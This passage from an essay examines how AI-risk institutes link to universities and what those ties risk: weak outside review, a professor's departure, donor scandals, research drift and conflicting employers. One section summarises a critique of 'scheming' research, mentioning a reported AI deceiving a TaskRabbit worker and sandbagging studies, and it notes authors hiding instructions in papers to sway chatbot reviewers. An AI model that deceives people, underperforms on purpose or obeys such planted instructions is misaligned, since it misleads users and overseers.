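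A degree partnership would best suit an institute with a stable body of knowledge and enough permanent researchers to teach it. Perimeter had both in theoretical physics. AI-risk research is younger, and its specialists still disagree about which methods belong in a first course.

| Kind of link | Case | Who connects the two sides | What each side supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint appointment | LawZero, a non-profit | Bengio, its co-president and a professor at the Université de Montréal | The university has the students, LawZero the research programme, and Mila the administration |
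| University researchers as founders | Transluce, a non-profit | Steinhardt from Berkeley and Schwettmann from MIT | The founders bring their expertise, and Transluce employs its own staff |
| Former hosted team | GovAI, a non-profit since 2021 | Former Oxford staff and professors elsewhere | Oxford was once the host, and GovAI now runs itself |
| Visiting arrangement | Center for AI Safety, a non-profit | The philosophy fellows of 2023 | Universities employed many of the fellows, and the institute paid for the visit |
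| Shared name | MATS, now a non-profit | The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative | The initiative lent its name, and MATS ran the training |
| Outside support for hosted centres | BERI, a charity | Staff and contractors whom BERI pays | Universities employ the professors, and BERI buys services for them |
| Occasional co-authorship | MIRI, a non-profit | Individual academics | Each side contributes its own researchers' time |
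| Degree partnership | None known | – | – |

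## What AI-risk institutes put at risk through these ties

AI-risk institutes are tied to universities mainly through individual people, so the universities check very little of the institutes' work. An institute can publish work under a professor's name without anyone outside the institute having examined it, and can lose the tie when that professor moves. It may also suffer when a partner or donor is disgraced, start choosing research questions that please a department, or rely on people who also answer to a company or a government.

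### A title does not review the work

When a university makes an institute's researcher an adjunct professor, it reviews that person's record, usually once, but doesn't review what the institute publishes afterwards. A paper gets scrutiny when its authors send it to people who have no reason to favor it, and a professor can skip that step as easily as anyone else.

*Publish or perish* (Krueger, 2023) recounts a few conversations with AI safety researchers outside academia, whom David Krueger had urged to publish in machine-learning venues. They answered first that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, then that they didn't know how to write such papers, and finally that they were busy and nobody wanted to write them. Krueger suggested making their funding depend on work that outsiders could follow. Krueger also added, "cynically", that staying out of journals protects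 a researcher's work from competition, because newcomers have to ask the researcher about it and nobody more skilled turns up to make it obsolete.

These are remembered conversations, which Krueger calls "stylized", so they can't show how common the attitude is. But none of the three reasons is about whether peer review improves research.

Readers of the post made better arguments. One thought that getting results into a conference could halve the time left for research, and do more harm if it changed which projects people chose. Another replied that publication mostly benefits others while the burden falls on the author, so researchers who weigh only their own interests will publish too little. A third, who had moved from neuroscience to writing on an internet forum, called waiting for peer review "an insane slowdown" when readers could respond in the comments (*Publish or perish*). The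 burden of publishing is lighter for an institute than for a lone researcher, since an institute can hire an editor to turn rough posts into papers.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for outside checks in ten papers on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. None cited an independent replication, a third-party audit or an external attempt to break its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some substance. Navaie coded the papers alone, and with so few papers, the true rate of outside checking could be as high as 28%. The pilot had no comparison group, and such checks may be just as rare elsewhere in machine learning.

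### Apes and scheming machines

The most detailed criticism of the field's insularity concerns research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals people did not intend. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

Attempts to teach chimpanzees sign language began well. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs in a few years and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Then Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and counted the signs. The videos showed the trainers unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs they expected. One "sentence" of 16 signs was a string of repeated demands for an orange. Terrace published the negative results in 1979, and funders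 withdrew from the whole field.

Summerfield and colleagues found similar weaknesses in studies of scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, vague theory, and language that too readily attributed intentions to models. In one famous anecdote, GPT-4 deceived a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-job website, into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. In a study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, the researchers had told the model to give wrong answers, so it may simply have been following instructions. As far as Summerfield and colleagues could see, none of the main studies they reviewed had been formally peer reviewed. A small, overlapping group of authors had written most of them, which made groupthink a constant risk.

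Summerfield and colleagues did not conclude that scheming was unlikely in future models. They praised the field for releasing data and code, and singled out an Anthropic study for its well-matched control condition. Their criticism covers studies published by mid-2025, so readers have to judge later evidence on its own methods.

The comparison suggests that a university tie would not have prevented these problems. Terrace was at Columbia and at first shared the general enthusiasm. The early claims about Washoe appeared in *Science*, and the claims about Koko, a gorilla said to know over a thousand signs, appeared in another academic journal. The field changed course because Terrace counted all the results, including those that went against his hopes. Any institute can do the same without a university tie.

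### Speed and bad reviewers

Many researchers in the field consider peer review too slow for AI. Adam Gleave, the founder of the non-profit FAR.AI, told Transformer that by the time a big paper reaches a conference, people have usually seen it on Twitter. Summerfield and colleagues partly agree, because AI models, unlike chimpanzees, improve every few months, and adding every possible control could delay a study until it hardly mattered. But they still think the field has gone too far in favouring speed.

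Reviewing in computer science is also often poor. Reviewers are busy and unpaid, and some now have ChatGPT do the job. ICML, a major machine-learning conference, has condemned this and banned authors from hiding instructions in their papers to get favorable reviews from chatbots. The NIPS experiment found that separate committees often disagree about the same papers, so acceptance is weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

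Some researchers are responding to bad reviewing by trying to find better reviewers. *An alignment journal* (MacKinlay and Riedel, 2026) announced a peer-reviewed journal that will start with theoretical and conceptual work, which machine-learning conferences serve badly. A second post with the same title describes the journal's likely features. Reviewers would earn roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper, and for each accepted paper, one reviewer would write a public guide to its strengths and weaknesses. The editors hope eventually to publish within about a month of submission. They expect reviewers to cost about $3,000 a paper, which is small compared with the $50,000 to $200,000 they estimate it costs to produce a typical American research paper. They also admit that outsiders may see the payments as another way for researchers to "pocket philanthropic money".

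An institute can publish at peer-reviewed conferences for years without working with anyone who doubts its priorities. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship across 6,442 papers from twelve conferences. They separated AI safety, which they associate with long-term and existential risk, from AI ethics, which deals more with bias and present harms. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same category. The divide may be less stark than this suggests, because about half of the researchers in the network had keywords from both fields in their papers.

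### When the professor leaves

An institute whose only link to a university is one professor loses that link when the professor retires, falls ill or takes another job. It also loses access to the professor's students, and people who trusted it because of the professor may trust it less. LawZero's ties to the Université de Montréal, for example, run largely through Yoshua Bengio.

No study has measured how often such links break. The closest evidence is Roytburg and Miller's co-authorship map, in which 5% of papers supplied more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. When they removed the 200 best-connected authors, about 4% of the network, the share of collaborations within a category rose from 83.1% to 89.7%. They didn't study affiliations, but an institute's university contacts probably depend on a few people in much the same way.

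Having a second or third professor makes it much more likely that at least one will stay. If each has a one-in-ten chance of leaving in any year, the chance that a particular professor is still there after five years is 0.9^5, or 59%. The chance that at least one remains is 83% with two professors and 93% with three. But this assumes that they leave independently. If all three hold titles in the same department, a new head could let all three titles lapse.

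An institute is better protected against one person's departure if it has its own staff. Paul Christiano founded the non-profit Alignment Research Center and later took a US government post. The center continued under Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher. An institute can also sign an agreement with the university, so that the link depends on administrators rather than one person, but administrators also change jobs and may know less about the institute's work.

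### When a partner or funder is discredited

An affiliation lets each side benefit from the other's reputation, but it also means that a scandal at one can hurt the other. Oxford had to investigate Nick Bostrom's racist email because it employed him. If a university had only given him an adjunct title, it could probably have withdrawn the title with much less procedure, but newspapers would still have named the university. In Canada, the damage could have spread from universities to an institute. If CAUT had censured Waterloo and Laurier, the Balsillie School would have found it harder to recruit, and CIGI would have suffered too.

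Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, gave large sums to AI-risk research in 2022. FTX collapsed that November, and a jury convicted him of fraud a year later. This is the field's best-known funding scandal, though it had little to do with universities. In 2023 FTX's bankruptcy lawyers sought records from the Center for AI Safety about $6.5 million it had received from the exchange. The request did not accuse the center of wrongdoing, but it shows that an institute may have to repay a grant it has already received. If the institute has promised part of that money to a university for students or salaries, the university's funding is also at risk.

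A university might not vet donors more carefully than an institute would. The law firm Goodwin Procter reported in 2020 that MIT had accepted ten gifts worth $850,000 from Jeffrey Epstein, nine of them after his 2008 conviction for sex offences. Joi Ito, the director of the MIT Media Lab, had resigned in September 2019. An institute affiliated with MIT would have had no say in any of those gifts.

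Separate legal identities limit the damage because neither side normally owes the other's debts. An affiliation agreement can also let either partner suspend the use of its name during an investigation. Neither measure helps much if the institute has only one donor. Wallsten calls a single funding source "a single point of institutional failure", and adding university affiliations does not reduce that risk.

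### Drifting towards what departments reward

University departments promote people for publishing papers in respected venues. An institute whose researchers hope for university posts, or whose professors still want promotion, will tend to choose questions that produce such papers, even if no one tells it to. The Future of Humanity Institute's early staff felt this pressure at Oxford.

In machine learning, the pressure could push an institute towards the capabilities work it worries about. The journal's editors say the main conferences over-emphasise short-term capabilities at the expense of long-term understanding. Navaie similarly criticises mainstream research for rewarding good average performance, whereas safety depends on the rare cases in which a system fails badly. A method that scores 99.9% on a test is publishable, but an AI-risk institute should probably study the 0.1% of cases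 in which it fails.

Independent bodies also drift. Wallsten's survey of AI governance organisations found them doing what they could measure. Meta's Oversight Board, for instance, rules on individual posts, and national AI safety institutes test models. Donors also create fashions in research. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour, became so popular with funders and trainees that some academics in neighbouring fields took it up. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe attributed its appeal partly to students' need for advisors and funders' need for grant recipients.

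An institute that is free of a department's preferences may therefore adopt its donors' instead. Depending on both might even help if the department and the donors want different things. An institute can also protect its own choices by setting its research questions before it discusses where to publish, and by promoting people for useful work that no journal would take. These measures are hard to apply to a researcher who plans to return to a university in two years and needs a publication record.

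### Serving more than one master

A professor who works for an institute, a university and an AI company may learn things in one role that would be improper to use in another. Employers can also restrict what the professor publishes. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff reviewed the company's research, and that their comments were mostly about appearances. The former employee also said people avoided some projects because they didn't expect to be able to publish them. The source was anonymous and described one company, but a professor who joins a company part-time may have to accept similar terms.

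Senior people without ties to AI companies are hard to find. The alignment journal's first advisory board has four members. Two work at Google DeepMind, and one of them is also an honorary professor at the Australian National University. The third is chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute and used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI. The fourth is a professor at the University of Texas who has been a visiting researcher at OpenAI. When a reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered to fund the journal, a member of its team replied that the money was probably not worth the risk of being biased or seeming biased.

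Government posts can also limit what researchers may accept, and the journal's editors expect that reviewers who work for government bodies often won't be allowed to take payment. *Lessons from a Chimp* lists only the UK AI Security Institute as its authors' affiliation, although one of them, Christopher Summerfield, is also a professor at Oxford. A reader who saw only that affiliation could take the paper for a government's view of its critics, or miss the experience in experimental psychology behind it.

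According to Transformer's sources, people in AI safety generally handle these conflicts in good faith. But the same people often fund, employ, befriend and live with one another, and outsiders can't easily check how well they deal with the conflicts. The usual remedies are to publish every paid role, keep people out of decisions that affect their other employers, and agree in advance who may see or delay a draft. Tenure at a university can also protect researchers, because a tenured professor who quarrels with a company or donor still has a salary, but an adjunct title doesn't provide that security.

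### Doing without a university

In March 2026, Wallsten proposed an AI governance institute whose legal and financial structure is meant to remove several of these risks. He is president of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank in Washington, but the proposal is his own. The institute would have ten senior scholars, four postdoctoral researchers and its own board, and it would be located far from any capital city. AI companies and foundations would contribute to a $250 million endowment. They could never take their money back, and they would get no board seats or veto. The precedent is Meta's Oversight Board, which has $280 million in a trust that Meta cannot reclaim.

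At a 5% draw, the endowment would yield $12.5 million a year, only slightly more than the $11.6 million Wallsten estimates for running costs. If a market downturn cut the endowment by a fifth, the same draw would yield $10 million, about $1.6 million less than running costs. Wallsten therefore recommends several sources of income, which would give some funders influence again.

The timing is also a problem. Wallsten wants the institute to prove itself first and to raise the endowment during its first two years, when it would cost between $3 million and $9 million a year. During those years it would need donors who could still stop giving. Wallsten notes that founders influence an institution most when it is created, and this institute would have the least protection from them at that point.

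It would then have to persuade people to read its work. Wallsten advises building a reputation through good early research rather than hiring famous names for legitimacy. That is slow, and the intended readers are mostly policymakers. Doberstein found that Canadian officials trusted the same research less when it appeared to come from a think tank. The budget allows $1.57 million a year, more than an eighth of the total, for editing, workshops and getting papers to officials before they make decisions, but a university-backed institute would also have to spend some money on this.

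The Santa Fe Institute, which is famous and independent, shows how long a good reputation can take to produce money. Its founders hoped for a $300 million endowment. Four decades later, according to Wallsten, it was living on $9 million to $11 million a year and running repeated deficits.

A new institute can build a reputation sooner if its staff are already known for work done elsewhere. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and Timaeus, an alignment research group, had founded a non-profit called Sequent to develop safety techniques for superintelligent AI. Its founders already have a record that readers can check, but few other new institutes can recruit such a team.

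Wallsten would let the proposed institute keep university affiliations as long as no university governed it. It would also host 20 to 30 visitors a year, many of them presumably professors on leave. A freestanding institute can therefore get people and criticism from universities without depending on them for money or permission. Without the endowment, though, it would still be at risk, mostly from donors getting nervous rather than from hostile faculty.

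### Three offers to an institute of twenty

Suppose an American institute employs twenty researchers to study whether AI systems deceive their users. Each costs $200,000 a year, for a total of $4 million. A nearby university offers the institute a choice between three adjunct titles, a shared master's programme for ten students, and help setting up a visiting scheme.

Each title holder would probably spend about a day a week supervising students and attending meetings. That comes to $120,000 of research time. Supporting ten master's students at Perimeter's rate would cost about $290,000 a year. If teaching and examining them took the equivalent of two full-time researchers, the master's would cost $690,000 in total, or somewhat less if the university waived tuition. Bringing in eight people under the visiting scheme would cost $400,000 to $600,000, based on Wallsten's stipends of $50,000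 to $75,000 for three to six months.

| Offer | What the institute gets | Yearly cost | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three adjunct titles | Students to supervise and better credentials for three people | About $120,000 in time | One department could end all three, and the other 17 researchers gain little |
| Shared master's | Ten trained graduates a year with a degree that employers recognise | Up to about $690,000 | Students stranded if the partners quarrel, and a syllabus that dates quickly |
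| Visiting scheme | Eight outside researchers a year, who take their impressions home | $400,000 to $600,000 | Little lasting access to students, and visitors with loyalties elsewhere |

The visiting scheme suits this institute best. It could continue if the university withdrew its help, and the institute could invite people from many departments and countries. The institute could also reserve some places for researchers who doubt its conclusions, as several of the Center for AI Safety's philosophers did, because eight visitors who already agreed with it would add very little scrutiny. If money ran short, it could invite four people instead of eight the next year without breaking a promise.

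If the three researchers want students, the adjunct titles are also worth accepting, preferably from more than one department. In Canada the titles might come first, because they can lead to public research grants. The master's should wait, because teaching a subject that changes every few months would take a tenth of the institute's research time, and having students halfway through a degree would make it very hard to leave a bad partnership. An institute with a secure endowment and a settled syllabus could reasonably decide to start the master's now.

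None of the three offers includes outside review of any paper. If the institute produces twenty papers a year, paying independent critics the alignment journal's rate of $3,000 a paper would cost $60,000, about as much as one visitor.
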